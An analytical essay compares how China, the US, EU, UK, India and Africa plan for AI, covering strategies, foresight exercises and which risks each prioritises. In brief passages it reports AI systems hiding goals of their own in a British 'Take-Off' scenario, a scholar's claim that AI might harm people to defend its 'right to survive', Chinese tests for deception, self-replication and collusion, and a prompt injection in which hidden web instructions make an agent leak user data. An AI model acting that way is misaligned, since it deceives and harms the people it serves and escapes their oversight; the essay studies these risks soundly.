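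China's 15th Five-Year Plan makes AI part of general economic policy. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. The planners aim to raise the core digital industries' share of GDP from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. They label this target "anticipatory", like the one for GDP growth, so it is closer to an official projection than to an order, whereas the target for grain production capacity is "binding".

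A shortage of venture capital, wasteful competition between local governments and unexpected technical bottlenecks could hold China back, according to Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*. The article also warns that AI could spread so quickly that the state cannot manage the social disruption. Ben Murphy, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says an older problem is that far more of China's research breakthroughs than America's come from state universities and institutes, which are poorly connected to the companies that could use them.

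### India and Africa: development on small budgets

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 104 billion rupees (some $1.25 billion) over five years. The largest share pays for compute, which start-ups and researchers can rent at subsidised rates. The government initially sought at least 10,000 AI chips and had about 38,000 available by late 2025. The Mission is still modest in scale. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, which averages more per day than the Mission's whole five-year budget.

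NITI Aayog's growth study estimates that adopting AI across existing industries could add $500–600 billion to India's annual GDP by 2035, with banking and manufacturing among the main beneficiaries. Its jobs study finds that employment in technology services could fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to about 6 million by 2031 if India does little. If the country retrains people and attracts new work, AI could create up to 4 million jobs within five years.

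These estimates are closer to statements of what NITI Aayog expects than most numbers in the table are, because it attaches conditions to them and includes a bad outcome. They are still part of a case for action. The jobs study recommends a national programme for AI talent, which looks more worthwhile when the gap between the two outcomes is wide.

The African Union's strategy has no comparable growth estimate. It calls on member states to build skills, data and infrastructure, and to use AI first in areas such as farming, health and education. Much of the early work is institutional, including helping governments write their own strategies. This order is sensible for a continent with so few data centres, but it leaves little that an outsider could measure by 2030.

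The Africa Declaration proposes a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. Even if fully raised, the fund would equal only about five weeks of the four American companies' planned spending for 2026. The $60 billion is a fundraising goal, not a budget, so it shows what the signatories think the continent needs but is weak evidence of what they expect to receive.

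African national strategies differ in what they offer the world. Rwanda, a small country, presents itself in its 2023 policy as "Africa's AI Lab", where foreign and local developers can experiment with the government's cooperation. Kenya's strategy for 2025 to 2030 concentrates on infrastructure, data and research, and aims to make the country a hub for building AI models. Nigeria relies more on having the continent's largest population, and a separate government programme is meant to train three million technical workers. All three governments are competing for some of the same investors, which is one reason to read their claims to leadership as advertising.

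### The United States, the EU and the UK

The US AI Action Plan contains more than 90 federal actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Its stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It mostly proposes to remove obstacles for private companies by cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and expanding the electricity grid.

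In its AI plan, the White House identifies slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as a bottleneck, and proposes test sites and sector-by-sector efforts to overcome it. It also supports open-weight models and exports of American AI. Reaching AGI is not one of the plan's goals, and these passages seem very similar to China's AI Plus policy.

The EU plans put more public money into catching up. AI Continent provides for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, supported by €20 billion from the wider €200 billion investment target. Apply AI directs about €1 billion towards adoption in sectors such as health care, energy and manufacturing. Both plans build on an earlier EU target for 75 per cent of companies to use AI, cloud services or data analytics by 2030.

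Official European figures show that the share of EU companies using AI rose from 13.5 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025. A Chinese essay from September 2026, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* by 周, puts the share at 13 per cent, close to the 2024 figure, and describes Europe as trailing China and the United States.

Britain's plan consists of 50 recommendations by the investor Matt Clifford, and the government accepted them all. Ministers cited an estimate that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year over a decade if the country embraced it fully. But in April 2026, according to the same Chinese essay, OpenAI suspended a plan to install 8,000 to 31,000 AI chips in north-east England because industrial electricity cost about four times as much as in America and a grid connection could take three to eight years.

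### Does America race to AGI while China spreads applications?

*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as intent on deep domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing is pursuing dominance through cheap, open-weight models that other countries will adopt. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, contrasts China's focus on specific sectors with the billions that Americans are investing in a "quest for superintelligence".

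Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that 13 listed Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, double the previous year's total. That is about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion of data centre investment in the United States.

But a company can spend little because it lacks money or chips. Rhodium Group finds that chip shortages held back Chinese investment and that revenues fall far short of covering the companies' plans. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Liang has also said publicly that he wants to create AGI, so his budget is a poor measure of his ambition. American spending, by contrast, may overstate ambition, because the data centres that train frontier models also serve ordinary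 paying customers.

The official wording is better evidence for the common view. China's annual government work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary on President Xi Jinping's July speech to the World AI Conference, did not mention it either. It calls AI a new engine of world growth and focuses on industry and applications. Influential figures outside government have expressed similar views. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, for example, has said that China focuses on using AI to solve practical development problems.

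The Five-Year Plan, however, mentions exploring paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and specialists disagree about how to translate the term. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, renders it as "general-purpose AI", which would mean AI with a wide range of uses, not human-like intelligence. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, accepts that reading for 2017 but rejects it for 2026, because the new plan lists general-purpose large models separately in the next sentence. Qian has the better case, since Xinhua, the state news agency, itself used "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) also calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

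Even so, "explore" is weaker than the "accelerate" that the plan uses throughout, and the plan sets no deadline or budget for it. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI without basing its strategy on it.

Chinese companies are less reserved. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal (cited in Jamestown Foundation, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*). The laboratory Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Executives have commercial reasons to talk like this, and one of the interviews Qian quotes took place just before Z.ai went public.

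The work that companies and laboratories report doing is harder to dismiss. In February 2026 the company MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training and that found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian points out that neither organisation used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", the American term for AI that builds better AI. A search of Chinese documents for American terms would miss both reports. The Shanghai researchers presented their project in the language of AI Plus.

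The two sides also picture AGI differently. Leading American laboratories expect progress to come mainly through software, as models become good enough at coding and research to produce their successors, which then do the same. Many Chinese scientists think AGI must also act in the physical world. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes developers first building a "brain" that handles language and images and can predict what will happen around it, then giving it hands and feet. The model trains on the results of its actions and tries again.

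Brookings treats "embodied AI" (robots, driverless cars and similar machines) as an alternative to the race for AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University sees interaction between such machines and the physical world as the final stage on the way to AGI. The same Chinese robot project can therefore count as an application in Washington and as AGI research in Beijing. The officials who fund it may not care how it is classified, since a shrinking workforce is reason enough to want robots.

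The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI is already central to Chinese state strategy, with the government building compute centres and setting standards while companies such as Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who defines AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the world, briefed the Politburo, which is some evidence of influence at the top. But the briefing shows only that leaders listened, and the compute centres would be useful for the government's AI Plus initiative even if AGI never arrived, so the case that China has a central state programme for AGI is still unproven.

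The American and Chinese governments' AI strategies are much more alike than comparisons between American companies and the Chinese government suggest. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) notes that the Trump administration appeared fairly sceptical of AGI and put more weight on keeping American technology dominant abroad. Chorzempa observes that both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and use, and favour open models despite the risks. They differ most over the role of the state, since Washington is removing barriers while Beijing directs investment and procurement.

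Comparing companies also narrows the gap. Leading laboratories in both countries say they are trying to build AGI. The American laboratories have several times as much money and better access to chips, and they speak of reaching AGI in months or a few years. The common claim therefore describes China's official targets fairly but is misleading about what Chinese developers are working on. After Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 surprised people who had believed that Chinese laboratories had no interest in the frontier, The Wire China published a rebuttal of that view.

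### Why a strategy is weak evidence of belief

A government that publishes an AI strategy is trying to change what other people do, including investors. The Chinese ministry official who reported adoption figures in December also said that the national AI fund would draw in private capital. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports in the DigiChina forum that some large Chinese banks responded to the government's priorities by aiming for around 30 per cent growth in loans to innovative companies. A cautious forecast would have been less useful for attracting funding, whatever the ministry privately thought.

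Officials also look to targets to see what will earn them promotion. According to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, Chinese local governments have rushed in recent years to build data centres to meet national goals, often without checking whether anyone needed them or the grid could supply them. Many officials were responding to the way their superiors assessed them, so the number of data centres would have overstated local confidence in AI. The new plan gives central planners more control over where data centres go.

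Foreign rivals also read these documents. The word "dominance" in the American plan and the Chinese plan's military language about storming "heavily fortified positions" both project resolve, as does President Trump's remark that "we are leading China by a lot", which opens Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). None of these statements shows how likely either government thinks it is to win.

Readers cannot simply discount every target, because some are too low. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University says Chinese clean-energy plans tend to "under promise, over deliver", and the country added about 950 gigawatts of solar power in the last five-year period. The AI industry target for 2025 was also far too low. Officials whose careers depend on meeting a target have good reason to set an easy one, while those trying to attract investors will prefer a very ambitious one.

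Provisions that are expensive or embarrassing for a government are better evidence of what it expects. China's finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in public procurement, so the government would pay more to depend less on foreign suppliers. The AI Plus policy instructs officials to assess the risks to employment and to steer innovation towards areas that create jobs. NITI Aayog published an estimate in which India's best-known export industry loses well over a million jobs. Neither government would have had much reason to write about risks to jobs if it expected AI to have only a minor effect on work.

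## What foresight exercises in each region foresee

Foresight exercises can include failures that a minister would be unlikely to announce in a national strategy. But the organisers choose what the experts consider, and those choices explain much of why American, British, African, Indian and Chinese exercises reach different findings.

### Four worlds on two axes

One common design is the scenario matrix. The organisers list developments that could go either way, pick two that are important and hard to predict, and describe the extremes of each. Combining these extremes gives four possible worlds, which writers then describe in detail. Planners can then ask how a policy would fare in each. Organisers usually stop at two developments because each additional one doubles the number of worlds, and five would give 32.

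The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, used this design in 2026 to study the world in 2035. One axis is the number of actors able to build frontier AI, from two or three up to dozens. The other runs from common, enforced rules for all major countries to a competing framework in each. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, has these names for the four worlds:

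| | Shared rules | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Few builders | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| Many builders | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

Neither axis covers how capable AI will be, so Contested Hegemony could describe a 2035 in which AI has barely improved or one in which it outdoes every human expert. The axes also leave out whether people can still control AI systems, so the four worlds can't show how likely the respondents thought a loss of control was.

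CFR invited its own members and those of the Council of Councils, an international network of foreign policy institutes, to answer a survey. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June, 237 of them complete. About 230 people gave details about themselves. Of these, 84 per cent were based in North America, 41 per cent were 65 or older, and 39 per cent considered themselves familiar with AI's technical development. East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 3 per cent, or about seven people. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for under 1 per cent, or at most two people, as did South and South-East Asia. The results are good evidence of the American foreign policy establishment's views, but they provide very little about those of experts in China, India or Africa.

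More than 80 per cent of respondents expected rules in 2035 to be more fragmented than shared, and just over half chose a score close to the fragmented end of the scale. They split over how many actors will build frontier AI, with 46 per cent leaning towards a few, 54 per cent towards many, and only 10 per cent choosing a score near the middle. The main disagreement is therefore between Contested Hegemony and Fragmented Multipolarity, the two worlds without shared rules.

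CFR suggests that respondents who expect concentration and those who expect diffusion disagree about how the technology will develop. If progress keeps depending on larger models, more data and more compute, few countries will be able to afford to develop frontier AI. If better algorithms or chips make development cheap, many will. This explanation is plausible, but CFR did not ask respondents for their reasons. Answers also differed widely by age, with 61 per cent of people aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those 65 and over. About 57 per cent of respondents under 65 expected concentration, so the overall majority for diffusion comes from the large number of older respondents.

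Respondents also judged how particular events would change their estimates. More than 65 per cent thought frontier capability would spread if developers released a leading model openly, or if states in the Global South pooled their compute. But 43 per cent thought a binding treaty would concentrate it. Brandt and Segal suspect these respondents had nuclear arms control in mind, which limits how many states can hold the weapon. A country without a frontier laboratory has reason to be wary of such a treaty.

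Some of CFR's headlines claim more than its survey questions support. In its summary, CFR writes that 64 per cent of respondents think the Global South can benefit meaningfully only through a fundamental shift in how AI is built. But CFR had asked which route was most likely if poorer countries do find new ways to develop, and none of the four options mentioned such a shift. The 64 per cent probably chose the option in which AI becomes cheap enough for "leapfrogging" (skipping stages of development). CFR also writes that more than 70 per cent see a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change, but respondents judged only what an accident would do if one happened.

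### Counting answers about a fixed year

A simpler method is to write statements about a future year and count how many experts agree. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, does this annually. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025. Of these, 58 per cent expected that by 2036 there would be AGI, defined as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task".

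The 58 per cent can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts forecasts, because it is a share of people, not a probability. If all 447 had put the chance of AGI at 51 per cent, every one could have answered yes. The question also fixed a single year, so someone who expects AGI in 2027 gives the same answer as someone who expects it in 2035.

Repeating the questions every year gives a rough idea of trends, although the sample changes each time. *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) reported that 56 per cent in the latest round expected AI to have a positive effect on world affairs over the next decade, against 58 per cent a year earlier. With a changing sample, that difference means little. The share who named job losses and disruption from technology such as AI as the biggest threat to global prosperity rose more clearly, from 6 to 14 per cent. *450 "Experts" Predict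 What The World Will Be Like In 2036* (Felton) reported that 73 per cent thought AI would make lethal battlefield decisions without a human involved.

The respondents came from 72 countries, but the appendix to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) lists 231 US citizens, 12 citizens of African countries, four Indians and one Chinese citizen. Aylward and colleagues report that 76 per cent of respondents from the Global South, who made up 18 per cent of the sample, expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036, against 54 per cent of the others. More than half of the Global South group came from Latin America and the Caribbean, and *Welcome to 2036* gives no separate figure for the group on AGI, so the comparison is weak evidence about African expectations of AI and almost no evidence about Indian or Chinese ones.

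### Official scenarios for 2030

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, varied only the pace of technical progress in its scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the *International AI Safety Report* drew on them. It rates AI in each scenario on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. If progress continues, AI systems in 2030 can do many digital tasks that would take a professional a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people in cognitive work.

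Hobbs and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities. Their evidence ends in October 2025. The lowest scenario has AI levelling off at roughly that month's abilities, and it has already failed as written because progress has continued. By February 2026, leading models could complete software tasks about 12 hours long roughly half the time, according to METR figures in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Because the OECD scenarios use a single variable, they can't show who owns the systems or who loses work.

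The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, used more variables than the OECD. In 2023 it consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave the 32 combinations mentioned above. The team compared every pair of outcomes and removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) used a similar technique, morphological analysis, to produce five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

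The 2026 update by the Government Office for Science has six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The five new scenarios are:

- **Slow Burn:** progress slows, use stays limited and few people lose their jobs.
- **Open Frontier:** progress slows, but open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, and Chinese systems become standard outside the United States and Europe.
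- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people stay involved and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy:** AI has similar abilities but replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
- **Take-Off:** AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, safety loses out to an arms race, and AI systems hide goals of their own.

CFR's matrix could not have produced Take-Off, which depends on capability and control. The British team added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities, so the scenario's inclusion is not evidence that the team thinks it likely. The team gives no probabilities, but it expects frontier development to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. Most of CFR's respondents leaned towards less concentrated development in 2035. Both views could be right if cheaper methods arrive after 2030.

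### Africa: a development model without AI

To build a quantitative model, researchers write equations that link factors such as schooling, population and economic output. They run the model on present trends, then change some inputs and run it again. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the change. The model can estimate effects only for the factors it contains.

*Africa 2043* is the main continental report of the African Futures programme at the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research institute. It uses International Futures, an open-source model from the Pardee Center in the United States. The researchers compare a "Current Path", or business as usual, with eight scenarios that each improve one area, and with a Combined scenario in which all these areas improve together. The scenarios run to 2043, when the third ten-year plan under Agenda 2063,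 the African Union's development programme, ends. Nardos Bekele-Thomas, chief executive of the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has endorsed the programme's forecasting website.

The Institute for Security Studies' *Combined scenario* lists eight areas: demographics and health, education, agriculture, manufacturing, trade integration, infrastructure and leapfrogging, financial flows, and governance. AI is not among them. It fits most naturally under leapfrogging, along with any other technology that lets a country skip a stage of development. The results can therefore show what better schools or freer trade might do by 2043, but not what happens if AI takes over much of the world's office work before then.

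South Africa's results show how the method works. According to a summary by the Hanns Seidel Foundation, a German political foundation, the economy grows by 2.3 per cent a year on the Current Path and by 4.4 per cent in the Combined scenario. By 2043, the faster-growing economy is 53 per cent larger. Compound growth accounts for this, since about 21 years at the two rates gives

(1.044 ÷ 1.023)²¹ ≈ 1.53

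Poverty falls less sharply, to 50 per cent instead of 58. Of the separate scenarios, manufacturing raises income per person most, while better governance reduces poverty most. The Institute for Security Studies calls its scenarios "an optimistic upper ceiling", because African countries are unlikely to make all these improvements at once.

The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa in the World* treats world politics as an outside condition and applies four global scenarios to the continent: a Sustainable World, a Divided World, a World at War and a Growth World. According to *Africa in the World Top 10 Takeaways*, income per person in Africa is 17 per cent lower by 2043 in the Divided World than in the Sustainable World, and extreme poverty is 55 per cent higher. Many national reforms could not offset effects this large, and African governments have limited influence over which scenario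 occurs.

Two smaller projects deal with AI directly. For the School of International Futures' *The future of AI in Africa*, four young researchers reviewed the literature, looked for early signs of change and held a participatory exercise, from which they developed four scenarios. The stated focus was inclusive and responsible AI, which is a hoped-for outcome as well as a topic. El Louadi (2024), at the University of Tunis, considers AI and demography together up to 2050. In his account, Africa lags behind in AI but has an advantage in its people, who could supply workers for an ageing Europe. He asks whether African migrants will be as proficient with AI as Europeans.

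### India: two futures for technology jobs

India's closest counterpart, NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), is narrower and sets out two futures for an earlier date, 2031.

| Sector | 2023 | 2031, if India does little | 2031, if India acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

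In the good future, the two sectors together have 2.6 to 3.6 million more jobs than in 2023, fewer than the headline promise of up to 4 million new jobs. The 4 million is the difference between the good and bad futures in technology alone, so it includes jobs saved as well as jobs created.

Two assumptions produce most of the range. NITI Aayog expects the industry to grow by 3 to 9 per cent a year and the price that clients pay per full-time worker to rise by 5 to 8 per cent. If the industry's revenue grows at rate *g* and revenue per worker at rate *p*, the number of workers changes each year by a factor of

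(1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *p*)

Starting with 7.75 million workers in 2023, slow growth and fast-rising prices would leave about 5.3 million after eight years, while fast growth and slow-rising prices would give about 10.5 million. These rough reconstructions are close to NITI Aayog's 6 and 10 million. The outcome depends on whether Indian firms find new business faster than each worker becomes more productive.

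How many technology jobs India loses depends partly on how fast frontier AI advances. NITI Aayog cites an analysis by the consultancy BCG, which found that AI had made software development 10 to 20 per cent more productive overall. That figure now looks low. Even in Slow Burn, the British scenario with the least disruption, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. If that is right, a loss of a fifth to a quarter of India's technology jobs may not be the worst case.

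Six of the seven members of the expert council came from companies, including IBM, Infosys and BCG itself, and none represented workers. They know the industry well, but their firms would benefit from the national training programme that the roadmap recommends. NITI Aayog's chief executive, B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, wrote in its foreword that choices made now would decide whether India loses technology jobs or creates them. He was much more optimistic at the launch of another NITI Aayog roadmap. People Matters' *AI to create jobs not cut them, and boost India’s GDP* quotes him as saying that "AI is not a job destroyer but a job enhancer," though he made this conditional on training.

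### China: rating 922 technologies

China's engineers have taken part in foresight on a much larger scale. The Chinese Academy of Engineering and the National Natural Science Foundation began a study of technology up to 2040 in 2021. *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用* (周, 张 and colleagues, 2024) describes the study's methods and results, including a two-round Delphi survey across 11 fields. In the first round, 2,362 experts assessed 897 technologies. The organisers then revised the list to 922, which 2,925 experts assessed in the second round with access to the first-round results. About 30 per cent of those invited took part.

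For each technology, the experts rated its importance and China's level of research, named the leading country and estimated when the technology would become a reality. They also chose from ten possible obstacles. The organisers gave more weight to experts who knew the technology well.

The experts put China level with the rest of the world on more than half of the technologies, and ahead on some. They expected China to reach most of them up to four years after the world as a whole, and 59 of them first or at the same time. Information and electronics was among the fields where they rated China weak on a large share of technologies. The list of obstacles included foreign restrictions for the first time, but the obstacles that mattered in every field were research funding, skilled people, and industrial capacity and scientific resources. This finding about obstacles averages over fields as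 different as farming and aerospace, so it doesn't show that chip controls are unimportant for AI.

周 and colleagues treat AI mainly as a set of applications and research directions. They describe it as moving towards solving problems in particular fields, and they include brain-inspired computing and virtual models of the human body among the potentially disruptive technologies. They do not mention AGI. Their method makes AGI easy to miss, because experts who rate 922 technologies one at a time have no obvious place to record a general system that could speed up most of them.

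The paper also gives some evidence of how well such surveys predict. In Japan, which has run them for decades, between 62 and 73 per cent of the technologies in the first seven surveys were eventually realised. That is a respectable record, but information technology changes faster than most fields, and about 61 per cent of its topics changed between two recent Japanese surveys, compared with about 45 per cent overall. Expert opinion can also shift within one study. The two rounds of an earlier Chinese exercise led to different conclusions about big data and advanced computing, according to 安, 李 and colleagues (2017) in *中国工程科技信息与电子领域2035技术预见研究*.

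The Ministry of Science and Technology has run its own foresight surveys, so the academy's study is one official view among several. Chinese companies publish outlooks too, such as Huawei's *智能世界 2035*. Its preface is by Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who made his career in France. He writes that AI is still at an early stage and its potential in industry is largely untapped. He looks forward to self-managing factories, farms and power grids. His outlook fits the official emphasis on applications, but Huawei also sells equipment for such systems.

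### Who can steer the frontier

| Exercise and end date | What varies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CFR, 2035 | Number of frontier builders, shared or competing rules | How capable AI becomes |
| Hobbs and colleagues, 2030 | Pace of progress | Ownership and jobs |
| Government Office for Science, 2030 | Six uncertainties | UK policy |
| Institute for Security Studies, 2043 | Eight areas of development | AI as a separate factor |
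| NITI Aayog, 2031 | Industry growth, price of work | Pace of frontier AI |
| 周 and colleagues, 2040 | Importance, timing and China's level for 922 technologies | AGI |

Participants in the American and Chinese exercises treated the frontier of AI as something their own country could influence. CFR's mostly American respondents considered events that the US government could bring about, such as taking over a laboratory or making an agreement with China. The Chinese engineers rated how far behind China was and what held it back, so that officials could decide what to fund.

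Elsewhere, the organisers mostly treated the development of the most advanced AI as outside their countries' control. NITI Aayog concentrates on training people to use and build on AI, while the pressure on Indian jobs comes partly from AI companies in the countries where India's clients are based. The African modellers vary schools, farms and trade, and take the state of the world from global scenarios. The British scenarios are similar, even though Britain is rich and has a strong research base. In Take-Off the United States controls access to the best systems, and in Transformation Economy Britain becomes more dependent on the United States.

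The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its scenarios so that departments could test their plans against each one, so the omission isn't evidence that its officials feel powerless. But they chose scenarios in which the decisive events happen in America or China, and in that respect their assumptions are closer to those of planners in Delhi than to those of CFR's members.

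## Which risks each community puts first

Risk documents show only a loose tendency for countries that build frontier AI to worry most about losing control of it, and for countries that import it to worry about what foreign systems do to their citizens. China builds frontier models, but its binding rules deal mainly with the content those models may produce. East African researchers have written some of the most direct arguments that poorer countries should prepare for an AI catastrophe. Western experts disagree about whether loss of control is a serious danger.

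Most official documents sort risks by type without ranking them, so a risk's place on a list is weak evidence of its importance. The measures a government has made compulsory and the risks its institutes spend money on testing for are better evidence.

### China: long lists and narrower rules

China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks. The list begins with opaque algorithms, bias and unreliable output, goes on to data leaks and cyberattacks, and ends with AI "attempting to seize control from humans".

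TC260's list runs from flaws inside the technology to effects on society. A takeover by AI belongs at the far end, so its last place does not mean that TC260 thought it the least important risk. The list also includes foreign restrictions on chip exports and threats to "ideological security". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the same document can cover a faulty model, a trade embargo and a subversive chatbot.

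TC260 and the national computer emergency response team revised the framework in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the revision. The new version gives more attention to open-weight models that criminals could retrain, falling demand for labour, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. For extreme situations it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control". According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. TC260 issued a third version in September 2026. Earlier that month, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination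 of AI and biology as risks.

The framework is guidance, however, and Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a smaller part. A TC260 document on generative AI, excerpted in Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), is much more precise about content than about dangerous capabilities. Providers must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day, which an inspector could check against server logs. The document's instruction to be cautious about models that can deceive people or copy themselves would be hard to check.

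China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue with China on catastrophic risks but objects that parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A model could pass a safety test in Beijing by refusing to discuss a banned political subject, behaviour that these critics consider unsafe.

### How one Chinese institute ranks loss of control

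The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology in a November 2025 report, which AI Safety in China summarised. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are not very severe but are likely and already possible. Loss of control over AGI gets "medium-low" priority because CAICT considers it very severe but unlikely soon. For this risk, CAICT recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

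A simple calculation of expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, could reverse that order. Suppose loss of control is a thousand times less likely than a data leak but 100,000 times as damaging. Its expected harm is then

100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100

times as great. CAICT's third variable pulls the risk back down. But the immaturity of the technology is presumably the reason CAICT thinks loss of control unlikely, so the method seems to count the same fact twice.

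CAICT's ranking also depends on when it expects more advanced AI to arrive. Someone who accepted the American forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could use the same method and rank loss of control near the top. Two experts can therefore agree on how bad an outcome would be but disagree about its priority because they expect the technology at different times.

Chinese testing focuses on near-term risks. CAICT says that Chinese evaluations mainly check compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. It has also done substantial work on cyberattack risks, testing 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and CAICT rated two models high-risk.

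CAICT's general safety benchmark, however, has narrowed. In April 2024 it included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. CAICT may have changed its priorities, or hallucination may be easier to measure and interest companies more.

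Popular software can also lead officials to give a risk higher priority. In March 2026 the emergency response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick OpenClaw, an AI agent, into leaking its user's data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", as AI Safety in China reported, and the topic passed a million views on a social network. TC260's later report on agents, described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, deals mainly with leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on what agents may do by themselves, which would help guard against loss of control even if adopted for other reasons.

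### Chinese researchers who study the extreme cases

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks that is much closer to Western laboratories' frameworks. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross. Four of the seven areas covered by the laboratory's first tests concern control: deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems, and AI research without human supervision. No model crossed a red line. In May 2026 Concordia AI's monitoring showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold.

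Several senior Chinese scientists have warned of disaster. Wasil and Durgin quote a paper by computer scientists at Peking University, who wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion "will inevitably be catastrophic". Fang Binxing, best known for designing China's internet censorship system, has written that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the legal power to suspend high-risk AI development, though he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

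It is hard to tell how common these views are. Wasil and Durgin call the Chinese scholars worried about existential risk an "influential minority", but in both China and the United States they searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. Their collection shows that some experts in both countries are concerned, but not how many dismiss the concern. Doubt about an intelligence explosion seems common in Chinese research circles.

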